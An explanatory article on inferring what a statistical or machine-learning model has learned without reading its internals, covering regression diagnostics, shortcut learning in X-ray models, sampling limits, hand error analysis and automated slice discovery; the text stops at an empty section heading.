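# How to find what a statistical model has learned without reading its internals: error analysis, data sampling and related methods

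## What can be known about a model whose internals cannot be read

A statistical model is a procedure that turns facts about a case into a prediction. It might predict a house's price from its size and location, or the probability of a disease from an X-ray image. People choose the procedure's general form but leave some quantities open. These quantities are called parameters, or often weights in neural networks. During training, a computer searches for parameter values that bring the model's predictions close to the recorded answers for a set of examples. The rule defined by the resulting values is what the model has learned.

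A straight line has two parameters, an intercept and a slope. Least-squares regression picks the values that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the data. If the result is y = 3 + 0.5x, a reader has the whole rule and can work out what the model will predict for any x, including unrealistic ones.

Neural networks train on the same principle, but they pass each input through many layers of arithmetic, and each layer works on the results of the one before. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used a network of modest size, with 6,963,081 parameters, to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. Large language models have many billions. The number of parameters is only part of the difficulty, because a single weight has no meaning of its own. Its effect depends on the values that reach it and on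 what the later layers do with the result. Medical guidelines ask researchers to publish the coefficients of a predictive model, but Zech and colleagues call that level of transparency "fundamentally incompatible with deep learning". Even if they had published all seven million parameters, doctors could not have learned from them how the network worked.

A model's internals are its parameters and the intermediate values it computes from them. Someone who cannot read them has three kinds of indirect evidence. The first is the training data. If every house with a swimming pool in the sales records is in the same rich suburb, a model may have attributed the suburb's effect on price to the pools. The second is the model's mistakes. If it underprices most houses near a new railway station, it has probably learned nothing about the station. The third is its answers to inputs chosen to test it.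 An analyst can remove the pool from one house's description, change nothing else, and see whether the predicted price changes. This is the most direct of the three, but it only covers what the analyst thinks to test, and ideas for tests mostly come from reading the data and the mistakes.

### Checks on models that anyone could read

Statisticians developed these methods before there were models with unreadable internals. They used them on regression because even an equation that can be read in full can misdescribe the data behind it. Francis Anscombe published four small datasets in a 1973 paper to show this. In the paper's opening, reprinted in DecisionStats' *Graphs in Statistical Analysis* (2011), he mocked the belief that "performing intricate calculations is virtuous, whereas actually looking at the data is cheating".

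*An EDA/Graphics Example*, a page from the handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, prints the four datasets, each with eleven pairs of x and y, and their summary statistics. These statistics are almost identical across the four. The mean of x is 9, the mean of y is 7.5, the correlation is 0.82 and the fitted line is y = 3 + 0.5x. The typical size of the residuals (observed minus predicted values) is also the same, about 1.24. Plotting the data immediately shows that the four datasets differ.

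| Dataset | What a plot shows | What the residuals show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Points scattered evenly about a line | No pattern |
| 2 | A smooth curve | Negative at both ends, positive in the middle |
| 3 | Ten points on a flatter line, one far above it | One of +3.24, the rest drifting steadily downward |
| 4 | Ten points at x = 8, one at x = 19 | Scatter at x = 8, zero at x = 19 |

A check on total error would pass all four datasets or fail all four, because the faults are in where the errors occur.

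The fourth dataset is flawed in a different way because one observation alone determines the slope. Statisticians measure an observation's potential to do this by its leverage, h. If the observation's y value rose by one unit and the analyst refitted the line, the prediction at that point would rise by h. For a line with one predictor, Carnegie Mellon University's *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015) gives h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², where x̄ is the mean of x and the sum is over all n observations. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the x values, so an observation far from the mean of x has high leverage whether or not it fits the pattern.

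How much an observation actually moves the fit depends on both its leverage and its residual. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, combined them into a measure that now goes by the name of Cook's distance:

D = (e² / (p s²)) · h / (1 − h)²

Here e is the residual, p is the number of parameters including the intercept, and s² is the estimated variance of the errors. D is the sum of the squared changes in all the predictions when the analyst deletes one observation and refits the model, divided by p s². The formula gives D from the original fit alone, so the analyst doesn't have to run the regression n more times.

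Take the odd point in Anscombe's third dataset, at x = 13 and y = 12.74. The line predicts 9.50 there, so e = 3.24. The squared distances of x from its mean add up to 110, which gives h = 1/11 + 16/110 = 0.236. With s = 1.236 and p = 2,

D = (10.50 / 3.06) × (0.236 / 0.583) ≈ 1.39.

OnlineStatBook's *Influential Observations* gives a common rule of thumb that values of Cook's D over 1 indicate too much influence, but warns against applying it thoughtlessly. The next largest value in this dataset is 0.30. Cook preferred to compare D with the confidence region for the parameters. On that scale, deleting the point moves the estimates to the edge of the 70% region, whereas Cook wanted the estimates to stay well inside the 10% region when any single observation was deleted. Without the point, the line becomes roughly y = 4.0 + 0.35x, and the other ten observations lie almost exactly on it.

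In the fourth dataset, the point at x = 19 has a leverage of 1/11 + 100/110, which is exactly 1. The line has to pass through this point, so its residual is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. In *Outliers and Influential Observations*, a set of course notes that runs these diagnostics in the statistics program R, the software returns no number for it. A search through the model's mistakes would never find this point, even though it has total control of the slope, because the model makes no error on it.

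Residuals measure a model's errors, while Cook's distance measures how much a single training example affects the fit, so they can single out different examples. Cook described four imaginary observations whose residuals ran from 1 to 5.2 times their standard errors. Only the two with the largest residuals looked like outliers, yet deleting any one of the four would shift the fit by the same distance, because those with small residuals had high leverage. In a well-known set of real employment figures for 1947 to 1962, the year with the largest residual relative to its standard error was 1956, but 1951 had the most influence on the fit, though it ranked first in neither residual nor leverage. Researchers later used influence functions, an existing statistical tool, to estimate the effect of training examples on neural networks, where refitting takes far more computation.

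Deleting one observation at a time can miss the effect of outliers that sit close together, and this weakness matters more as datasets grow. According to notes from Carnegie Mellon University, removing one such outlier may change almost nothing, while removing them all changes a great deal. The notes advise that "you have to think" at this point, because trying every group is impractical when 1,000 observations contain about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten.

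### Held-out data and shortcuts

Unlike a two-parameter line fitted to eleven observations, a network with seven million parameters can come close to memorising its training set. If it does, its residuals on that set will be small whatever rule it has learned. The standard remedy is to check the model on held-out data, which are examples the developers keep out of training. Zech and colleagues assigned 70% of the patients at their two training hospitals to training, 10% to tuning (for example, deciding when to stop training) and 20% to the final test, with each patient in only one group.

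Testing on held-out data reveals when a model has memorised its training examples, but not when it has learned a general rule that is wrong. For example, a model may rely on a shortcut, also called a spurious correlation, which is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is not what makes it right. Held-out examples from the same source contain the same coincidence, so the model still scores well on them.

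The pneumonia network was trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% carried a pneumonia label, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Its performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospitals combined, and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by which of the two hospitals they had attended scored 0.861 on the combined test. When the network was tested on each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it scored only 0.805 and 0.733.

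These figures make a shortcut likely but do not prove there is one. Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from both training hospitals. The images therefore contained information about the hospital that a pneumonia model could use. To test whether one would, they built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, and only the split between the hospitals varied. When the rates were equal, AUC was 0.739 on held-out images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

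The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise (the interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885). The researchers also could not rule out other differences between the patient populations. But those differences were the same in every version of the retraining experiment, so it is hard to see what other than the hospital could have made the two scores differ.

A network could also separate Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its inpatient ones without a single error. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

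Other models have failed in similar ways. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays lost half their predictive performance on images from new hospitals, and that training on images from a single region did not fix the problem. According to *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, developers often miss this failure because they test on the same population sample they trained on.

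### What a random sample can show

Nobody can look at every training example or every mistake of a large model, so almost all the evidence comes from samples. Two calculations give the limits of what a random sample can show.

One concerns the uncertainty of a share. Suppose an analyst reads n = 100 randomly chosen mistakes and finds that 30 of them involve blurred images. The observed share is q = 0.30, and the textbook 95% interval for the true share is

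q ± 1.96 · √(q(1 − q)/n),

which here is 0.30 ± 0.09, or 21% to 39%. That is enough to say that blur is a common cause, and not enough to rank it above another cause with 25 cases. Halving the width takes four times as many examples.

The textbook interval misbehaves when n is small or the share is close to 0 or 1. If none of 50 examples shows the fault, it runs from 0 to 0, as if fifty examples had settled the matter. The Wilson interval avoids this by moving its centre towards one half:

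(q + z²/2n ± z · √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 0 out of 50, Wilson's interval runs from 0 to 7%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares Wilson's interval with the textbook one for a model that finds 88% of the cases it should. With 300 cases, the two are nearly the same: the textbook interval is 84.3% to 91.7% and Wilson's is 83.8% to 91.2%. With 30 cases, the textbook interval is 76.3% to 99.6% and Wilson's is 71.9% to 95.5%, a difference large enough to matter when deciding whether the model is good enough. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the textbook method for fewer than a few hundred examples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares methods on simulated and real test results and recommends Wilson's for yes-or-no outcomes.

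A sample can also miss a property altogether. If a share f of the examples has the property, one random draw misses it with probability 1 − f, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f). Since ln 0.05 is very nearly −3, and ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small, n is about 3/f.

| Share f with the property | Chance that 100 draws miss it | Chance that 1,000 draws miss it | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
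|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 0.01% | practically zero | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | below 0.01% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 29,956 |

A single odd example seldom looks like a pattern, so seeing something once is often not enough. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least twice, the analyst needs about 4.7/f draws, where f is the fraction of draws in which it appears.

Used in reverse, the same formula gives the "rule of three", which says that if an event has not occurred in n cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presents the rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a complication can only exclude, with 95% confidence, a complication rate above about 5%.

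Both calculations assume independent random draws, which is often not the case in practice. For example, ten near-copies of one document provide about as much information as one. The results also apply only to the population the sample came from. Testing on another 100,000 held-out X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH would have narrowed the interval around 0.931 but would not have revealed the drop in performance in Indiana.

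### Different rules, same answers

Even with better sampling, two different rules can make the same predictions for every observation, so we can't tell them apart by their errors. In Anscombe's fourth dataset, the fitted line predicts 7.0 at x = 8 and 12.5 at x = 19. A step rule that predicts 7.0 whenever x is below 10, and 12.5 otherwise, matches the line for all eleven observations and therefore has the same residuals. But at x = 13, the line predicts 9.5 and the step rule predicts 12.5.

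The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the Kurosawa film in which four people give different accounts of one murder. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his illustration, in which two statisticians fit different models to the same data. Both are satisfied with their models after running the standard tests and looking at the residuals, but the models lead to different conclusions about how the world works. According to *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), models can also be indistinguishable on a randomly held-out test set while processing the data in substantially different ways. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) cites a proof that the effect is inevitable when a model learns from finite data.

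If many models fit about equally well, one of them may be short enough to read. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* argues that for most problems with noisy outcomes and data in tables, very simple models do about as well as complicated ones. Where that holds, it is a good reason to use the simple model. It helps much less with understanding a complicated model already in use, because a short equation with the same accuracy may follow a different rule, as the line and the step do. The argument is also about tables, so it is little guide to models of images or text.

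We can still eliminate some candidate rules by observing the model on new kinds of input, provided that the candidates disagree about those inputs. An observation at x = 13 would separate the line from the step. The Indiana X-rays ruled out some candidates for the pneumonia network but left several possible. Technicians at each training hospital had their own way of placing metal markers on patients, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital without the markers. Zech and colleagues could not say which of these traces the network had used.

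## Sorting a sample of a model's mistakes by hand

The most direct way to use a model's mistakes is to read some of them and count what they have in common, which practitioners call error analysis. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches the method in his online courses, gives the example of a model that decides whether a photograph shows a cat and is wrong on 10% of held-out photographs. A colleague notices that the model has mistaken some dogs for cats, and proposes spending several months improving how it handles dogs. Ng advises first spending ten minutes counting how many of the mistakes are photographs of dogs.

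The analyst draws about 100 mistakes from the held-out data, including both cats the model missed and other things it mislabeled as cats. The analyst then makes a spreadsheet with a row for each mistake, a column for each suspected problem (dogs, big cats such as lions, blurred pictures) and a column for comments. The analyst looks at each picture and ticks every column that applies, so a lion photographed in the rain may be ticked for both big cats and blur. If pictures altered with Instagram filters turn up halfway through, the analyst adds a column for them and rechecks the earlier rows. At the end, the analyst counts the ticks in each column.

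These mistakes should come from the held-out data that developers use for tuning, not from the final test set. Once developers have changed a model in response to particular examples, its score on those examples no longer reliably predicts how well it will do on new ones.

### What a count is worth

The total for each category limits how much a project to fix that category could lower the error rate. If the error rate is e and a share q of the mistakes fall in a category, eliminating those mistakes lowers the error rate to e(1 − q). With an error rate of 10%, and dogs making up 5% of the mistakes, a model that never again mistook a dog for a cat would still be wrong 9.5% of the time. If dogs made up half of the mistakes, eliminating those mistakes would lower the error rate to 5%.

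Both shares come from a sample, so they need confidence intervals. Wilson's formula with n = 100 gives the intervals below, which treat the 10% error rate as exact.

| Dogs among 100 sampled mistakes | 95% interval for their true share | Error rate with dogs handled perfectly | Range given the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% | 9.5% | 8.9% to 9.8% |
| 50 | 40.4% to 59.6% | 5.0% | 4.0% to 6.0% |

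The two ranges are far apart, so 100 pictures are plenty for deciding whether the dog project deserves several months.

The ceilings of different categories cannot be added together. In Ng's illustration, 8% of the mistakes are dogs, 43% are big cats, 61% are blurred and 12% have filters. These add up to 124% because some pictures fall into several categories. A blurred picture of a lion may also still be misclassified after the developers have dealt with blur, so the ceiling is a best case that real projects usually fall short of.

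A quicker way to sort mistakes is the confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. A computer can fill it in without anyone looking at a picture. Here is one for 1,000 photographs and the same 10% error rate:

| | Model's answer: cat | Model's answer: not a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 370 | 30 |
| Not a cat | 70 | 530 |

The model's mistakes are the 30 cats it missed and the 70 false alarms. Separating them is useful if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. But the matrix can only sort pictures by the classes in the dataset, so the dogs and lions are mixed together among the 70 false alarms, and the blurred pictures are spread over all four cells. The matrix is also only accurate if the recorded labels are correct, and it needs a fixed list of possible answers, which a language model writing free text does not have.

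### Reading every mistake on ImageNet

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was the main benchmark in computer vision for a decade. By 2022 the best models made so few mistakes on it that people could examine them all. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) did this for a network with three billion parameters. They used 20,000 test photographs for which experts had already tried to record every acceptable label, since many photographs show more than one thing. The network scored 96.3% and made 676 apparent mistakes.

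In 221 of these cases, the network had given an answer that no earlier model had given for that photograph, so nobody had judged it. Each of the five researchers judged all 221. They could see the recorded labels and the answers that earlier experts had rejected, and they could look through other photographs of a class to learn how broadly the dataset defined it. They discussed every case they disagreed on, then took the majority view. In one case, the network had called a yellow car a taxi, though only its colour suggested one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis, and found the same model of car with the same number plate design.

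The panel decided that in 140 of the 221 cases the network was right or the recorded label was wrong. It then reviewed the remaining 536 mistakes and overturned some earlier verdicts. In the end, 298 of the 676 supposed mistakes, or 44%, were correct answers, unclear cases or photographs with a faulty label. The network's accuracy rose to 97.9%. The proportion was similar when the panel reviewed 198 new answers from a second model (46.5%) and a sample of 100 mistakes on a newer set of photographs (47%). Almost half the effort of sorting the original 676 into categories would have gone into explaining errors that the network might not have made. Programs can search for some faulty labels, but the panel had to debate and research these cases.

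The panel gave each of the 378 remaining mistakes a category and a severity. In 64% of them, the network had confused two similar things, such as two breeds of dog. In another 14%, the photograph showed something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the network chose the nearest class, such as hamster for a chinchilla. The panel attributed a further 14% to spurious correlation. For example, the network labelled a photograph "desktop computer" when it showed a desk with a screen and a mouse but no desktop computer. The last 8% were unusual examples of their class. About 41% of the mistakes were "major", meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong, such as labelling a photograph of dough as a jigsaw puzzle.

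A confusion matrix would have shown very little of this. A thousand classes can form almost half a million pairs, and most of the pairs the network confused came up only once or twice. The two most common pairs, including American chameleon and green lizard, came up five times each. Vasudevan and colleagues concluded that cleaning or adding data for a few classes would not remove many mistakes.

They also pointed out that their design was biased because they only reviewed photographs that a model had got "wrong". If a recorded label was faulty and the models gave the same faulty answer, the photograph counted as a success and never reached the panel. The review could therefore find correct answers that had been marked wrong, but not the reverse.

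### Easy questions that the best models get wrong

Models still make mistakes that surprise people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three close variants. The Google researchers put every question six times to each of 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

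The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The stricter measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in all. If a model was right on c of its six tries at a question, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is 1 for six correct tries but 5/15, or one third, for five. The family's score is the product of the results for its four questions, and the best five models averaged 86%.

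The score of 86% means that the mistakes are concentrated on certain questions. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. An analyst who collects mistakes from a single run will therefore miss some of the questions that a model only occasionally gets wrong.

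Errors of visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). In another 8%, the model answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed.

A reader model (a language model used to read or grade other material) assigned these causes, rather than a person. The 5,552 wrong answers came from 1,492 combinations of a question and a model that had failed it. For each combination, the reader model received one of the wrong answers with the question, the reference answer and any picture, and chose a main cause. Kelly and colleagues assumed that the tested model's other wrong answers to the same question had the same cause. They spot-checked the labels but had no human annotators validate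 them. The reader model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, was also one of the 18 models under test.

As a check, they had a second reader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, repeat the work. The two chose the same cause 84% of the time. Some agreement would occur by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected from how often each reader uses each label. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.81, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 16% agreement. The second reader put 72% of the wrong answers down to perception, almost the same as the first. This is good evidence that the labels are repeatable. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because both readers had trouble with the visual questions themselves and could share a blind spot.

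The choice of questions also affects the 73%. Pictures accompany 58% of the questions, so more than half of the mistakes would fall on those questions even if mistakes were spread evenly. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed. The percentages therefore don't describe the mistakes people meet in everyday use. However, the first reader judged that only 3% of the wrong answers might be correct or defensible, whereas 44% of the "mistakes" on ImageNet were unsound. One likely reason is that the researchers had already thrown out 115 of 251 candidate families for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and similar faults.

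### Whether two people would sort them the same way

Mistakes are harder to sort when they occur in long tasks. Language models now often act as agents that carry out tasks in many steps, and some systems have several agents that exchange messages. When such a system fails, the analyst has to read the full transcript of the session and decide what went wrong and where.

In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues published the best-known set of categories for this, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They built it by reading transcripts, and it sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: faults in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and failures to check the result. Three annotators who independently labelled 15 transcripts reached high agreement, with a kappa of 0.88. But 15 transcripts are few for 14 categories, and the annotators belonged to the project that wrote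 the definitions.

Annotators in later studies have agreed less. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced MAST to four broader categories and trained its annotators on practice examples. Three of them, all with software experience, reached a kappa of 0.62 on the main category of each failure (using the version of the statistic for more than two people). Four experts in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), using a different scheme, reached only 0.398 on one judgement, whether the agents had properly grounded what they told each other. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) offers a reason for such differences: its annotators agreed more easily on failures that left concrete evidence, such as a code file that contradicts the agent's report, than on failures in the agent's judgement about its own work. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats disagreement between annotators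 as information, on the grounds that one failure can have several reasonable explanations.

Kappa only measures whether people apply a list of categories in the same way, so it cannot show what the list is missing. A list made from one kind of material will have gaps when someone uses it on another. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) drew 50 failures at random from problems that developers had recorded on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and judged that 39 fit none of MAST's categories. Cemri's transcripts came from systems of agents working on set tasks, whereas the GitHub failures arose while people were building, connecting and maintaining such systems.

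The size of the sample also matters. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed debates, in which several models discuss a question over multiple rounds and settle on one answer. Using language models for much of the work, they identified six broad categories of failure and 26 narrow ones, then measured how many of these a smaller sample would have contained.

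| Failed debates sampled | Share of the 26 narrow categories found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |

Fifty debates were enough to find all six broad categories, but finding rare categories takes many more. Only 14 of the 3,211 debates involved an agent misreading a tool's output, so a random sample of 100 would miss that category about 64% of the time.

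Even a familiar category with a simple name can mean different things to different people. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) show this in *Errudite*, which is also the name of their error analysis software. They recruited ten people who had built models for reading comprehension, a task in which a model picks out the words in a paragraph that answer a question. An earlier paper had sorted 50 mistakes of one such model, BiDAF, by hand. One category was "imprecise answer boundaries", where the model picks roughly the right words but too many or too few. The participants read that paper's description of the category and wrote a precise rule for it, which the software applied to all of BiDAF's mistakes.

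The resulting groups covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of the mistakes. One participant allowed the answer to be off by up to two words at either end, which gave 22.1%. Another required a high overlap with the correct answer, which gave 13.8%. Both rules are sensible readings of the description. Participants still rated the accuracy of their own versions at 4.8 out of 5 on average.

Every rule ran on the full set of mistakes, so none of this spread comes from sampling, yet it is wider than the sampling uncertainty from reading only 100 mistakes. BiDAF gave exactly the right answer 68% of the time. Perfect boundaries would raise that to 72% under the narrowest definition and to 82% under the widest. Reading more mistakes would not help with this problem, but writing the rule down before counting does, because other people can then apply the same rule or object to it.

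### A shared property is not a cause

A category names a feature that a group of mistakes share, which may not be what caused them. The analyst ticks "blurred" because the picture is blurred, and the tick is correct even if the model failed because the cat in the picture was upside down.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*. The paragraph mentions two arrangers of the theme, John Debney in 1996 and Murray Gold in 2005, and BiDAF answered Debney. The presence of another name may have distracted it, or it may have been unable to combine information from two sentences. It is natural to settle on the first explanation that comes to mind, and four of the ten participants suggested that BiDAF was prone to distraction by other names or numbers of the right type.

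The software found 192 mistakes that fitted this description. To test the explanation, the researchers replaced the wrong name or number in each paragraph with a meaningless symbol and ran BiDAF again. In 48% of cases, BiDAF gave the correct answer, so the distraction had mattered. In 29%, it gave a different wrong answer, nearly always another name or number of the same type, which still fits the explanation. In the remaining 23%, it chose the same place in the text even though only the symbol was left there, so something else must have caused these mistakes, although they fitted the same description.

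Categories named after a cause need particular care. When the ImageNet panel labelled a mistake a "spurious correlation", it was inferring from a photograph that the network had relied on a shortcut. For a few such mistakes, the researchers looked up the most similar training photographs, using the network's intermediate values to measure similarity. In one case the network had answered "dishwasher", and eight of the ten nearest neighbours showed piles of dishes with no dishwasher in view. This makes a shortcut more plausible, but to establish it the researchers would have had to change the training data and retrain, as Zech and colleagues did with pneumonia rates.

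An experiment of this kind gives some support to the "perception" label in *Humanity's First Exam*. Kelly and colleagues ran the models with more and with less reasoning before each answer. Averaged over the 18 models, extra reasoning raised the consistency score by 28.5 percentage points on questions about following strict instructions, but by only 1.9 points on counting objects in pictures. If the models miscounted mainly because their reasoning was hasty, extra reasoning should have improved counting more. The result is consistent with a problem in perception, though it does not show which part of perception fails.

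### Why the correct answers have to be counted too

A property may be common among a model's mistakes only because it is common everywhere, so a list of mistakes can mislead even when every tick is accurate. Suppose that 60 of the cat model's 100 mistakes are blurred photographs and five are photographs of dogs. Blur looks like the model's main weakness. Now suppose someone also looks through the 900 photographs that the model got right.

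| Property | Among 100 mistakes | Among 900 correct answers | Error rate with the property | Error rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 60 | 540 | 60/600 = 10% | 40/400 = 10% |
| Dog | 5 | 5 | 5/10 = 50% | 95/990 = 9.6% |

The model is exactly as accurate on blurred photographs as on sharp ones, but it gets half of the photographs of dogs wrong, even though dogs had seemed hardly worth attention. In general, the error rate among examples with a property is e × q/r, where e is the overall error rate, q is the property's share of the mistakes, and r is its share of all the examples. A list of mistakes is enough to estimate q, but estimating r also requires data on the examples the model got right.

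Classifying every dog correctly would still only lower the overall error rate to 9.5%, so a developer with limited time may reasonably leave these mistakes unfixed. But they matter to someone who wants to know what the model has learned, because it has evidently not learned to tell dogs from cats. They should also matter to the developer if the model is going to be used somewhere with many more dogs.

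BiDAF's supposed weakness for distractors looks much smaller after this correction. When the right answer was a name, number or similar item, BiDAF was exactly right 80% of the time, and it was still right 79% of the time when the paragraph also contained others of the same type. Distractors seem to cause many of the 192 mistakes, which made up 5.7% of all BiDAF's errors, but paragraphs with distractors are barely harder than the rest. Participants who had believed in the weakness dropped or revised that belief after making such comparisons.

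Researchers still often label only a model's failures, without labeling its successes for comparison. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult a stronger model, applied MAST's categories only to failed runs. It found many failures in which an agent had ignored advice, but those labels alone don't show how often agents ignored advice and succeeded. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures that the first reader examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Such doubt would be useful if it signaled a wrong answer, but the researchers did not label the correct answers, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether these models hedge any less when they are right.

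Pitre and colleagues compared the failed debates with 500 that had ended in the correct answer. Of these successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Faulty reasoning appeared in 35% of each group, so its presence in a failed debate explains little by itself. The failed debates much more often involved agreeing too early (71% against 20%) and sticking to a wrong reading of the question after a correction (60% against 8%).

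Two features of the study make these gaps look larger or less certain. First, some of the categories partly contain the outcome, since a group that never recovers from a wrong reading will usually end with a wrong answer. Second, the language model that labelled the successes did not know how the debates had ended, while the instructions for labelling the failures were written on the assumption that something had gone wrong. For this reason the researchers interpret only the large differences. A fairer comparison would mix successes and failures, hide the outcomes, and have the same reader label all of them under the same instructions.

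## Grouping mistakes automatically and comparing them across models

An analyst who reads mistakes one at a time can cover a few hundred examples and can miss properties they share. A program can go through a whole held-out dataset, including the examples the model got right, and look for groups with an unusually high error rate. Researchers call this search slice discovery. A slice is a group whose members share a describable property, such as photographs taken at night.

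Automatic grouping is most useful when nobody has recorded the property that the mistakes share. Some models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays rely on the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. These models often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who may not have been treated yet. The problem would be easy to find if X-ray archives recorded which patients had drains, but they often don't.

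### Finding slices with a program

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, state the problem formally. Let L be the loss on an example, which in the simplest case is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. A model underperforms on a slice S if

E[L | in S] > E[L | not in S] + ε,

where E is the average and ε is a margin that the analyst chooses. Given a trained model and a set of labelled examples, the task is to produce rules that pick out such slices. The inequality alone is not enough, because the set of all the model's mistakes satisfies it and explains nothing. A slice must also be coherent, meaning that someone who knows the subject would recognise what its members have in common.

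Their method, also called Domino, has three steps. The first turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar examples get similar lists. For photographs, the embeddings come from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. CLIP puts pictures and text in the same space, so a picture of a snowy street lies close to the words "snowy street". The analyst needs only the answers of the model under study, because CLIP is a separate network.

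The second step sorts the examples into clusters. Clustering on the embeddings alone would put similar pictures together whether or not the model had got them right. Domino instead assumes that each slice j has its own typical range of embeddings z, its own mix of true labels y and its own mix of predictions ŷ. It adjusts all of these to maximise the sum, over all examples, of

log Σⱼ P(j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ.

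The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to appearance. If γ is 0, mistakes have no effect on the clusters. If γ is very large, the clusters nearly match the cells of a confusion matrix. At values in between, one cluster might contain pictures of empty sky for which the model predicted a bird.

In the last step, Domino describes the slice in words. It averages the embeddings in the slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. It then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the closest match. Without the subtraction, the closest phrase for a slice of cats in snow might be "cat".

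To test the method on models with known faults, the researchers made 1,235 test cases from photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some they made one type of example rare in the training data. In others they made a property correlate with the label, or corrupted some of the labels for one type of example. Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its first choice of phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of fault, which is impressive with thousands of phrases to choose from. But Domino missed most of the planted slices, so an analyst who runs it and finds nothing has only weak evidence that the model has no such faults.

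On photographs, when the fault was a shortcut, Domino's clustering found the affected slices less reliably than the much simpler method of splitting the examples by the cells of the confusion matrix. This is probably because a shortcut already separates the two types of mistake. For example, a model that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs will raise false alarms for patients with drains and miss collapsed lungs in patients without them.

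Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried embeddings from the last layer of the faulty model itself. On photographs, these were nearly 15 percentage points less precise than CLIP's, although the gap was much smaller for shortcuts. A model's internals are therefore not necessarily the best place to look for its weaknesses, because a distinction it has failed to learn may appear only in an outside network's embeddings.

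### Whether the slices help people

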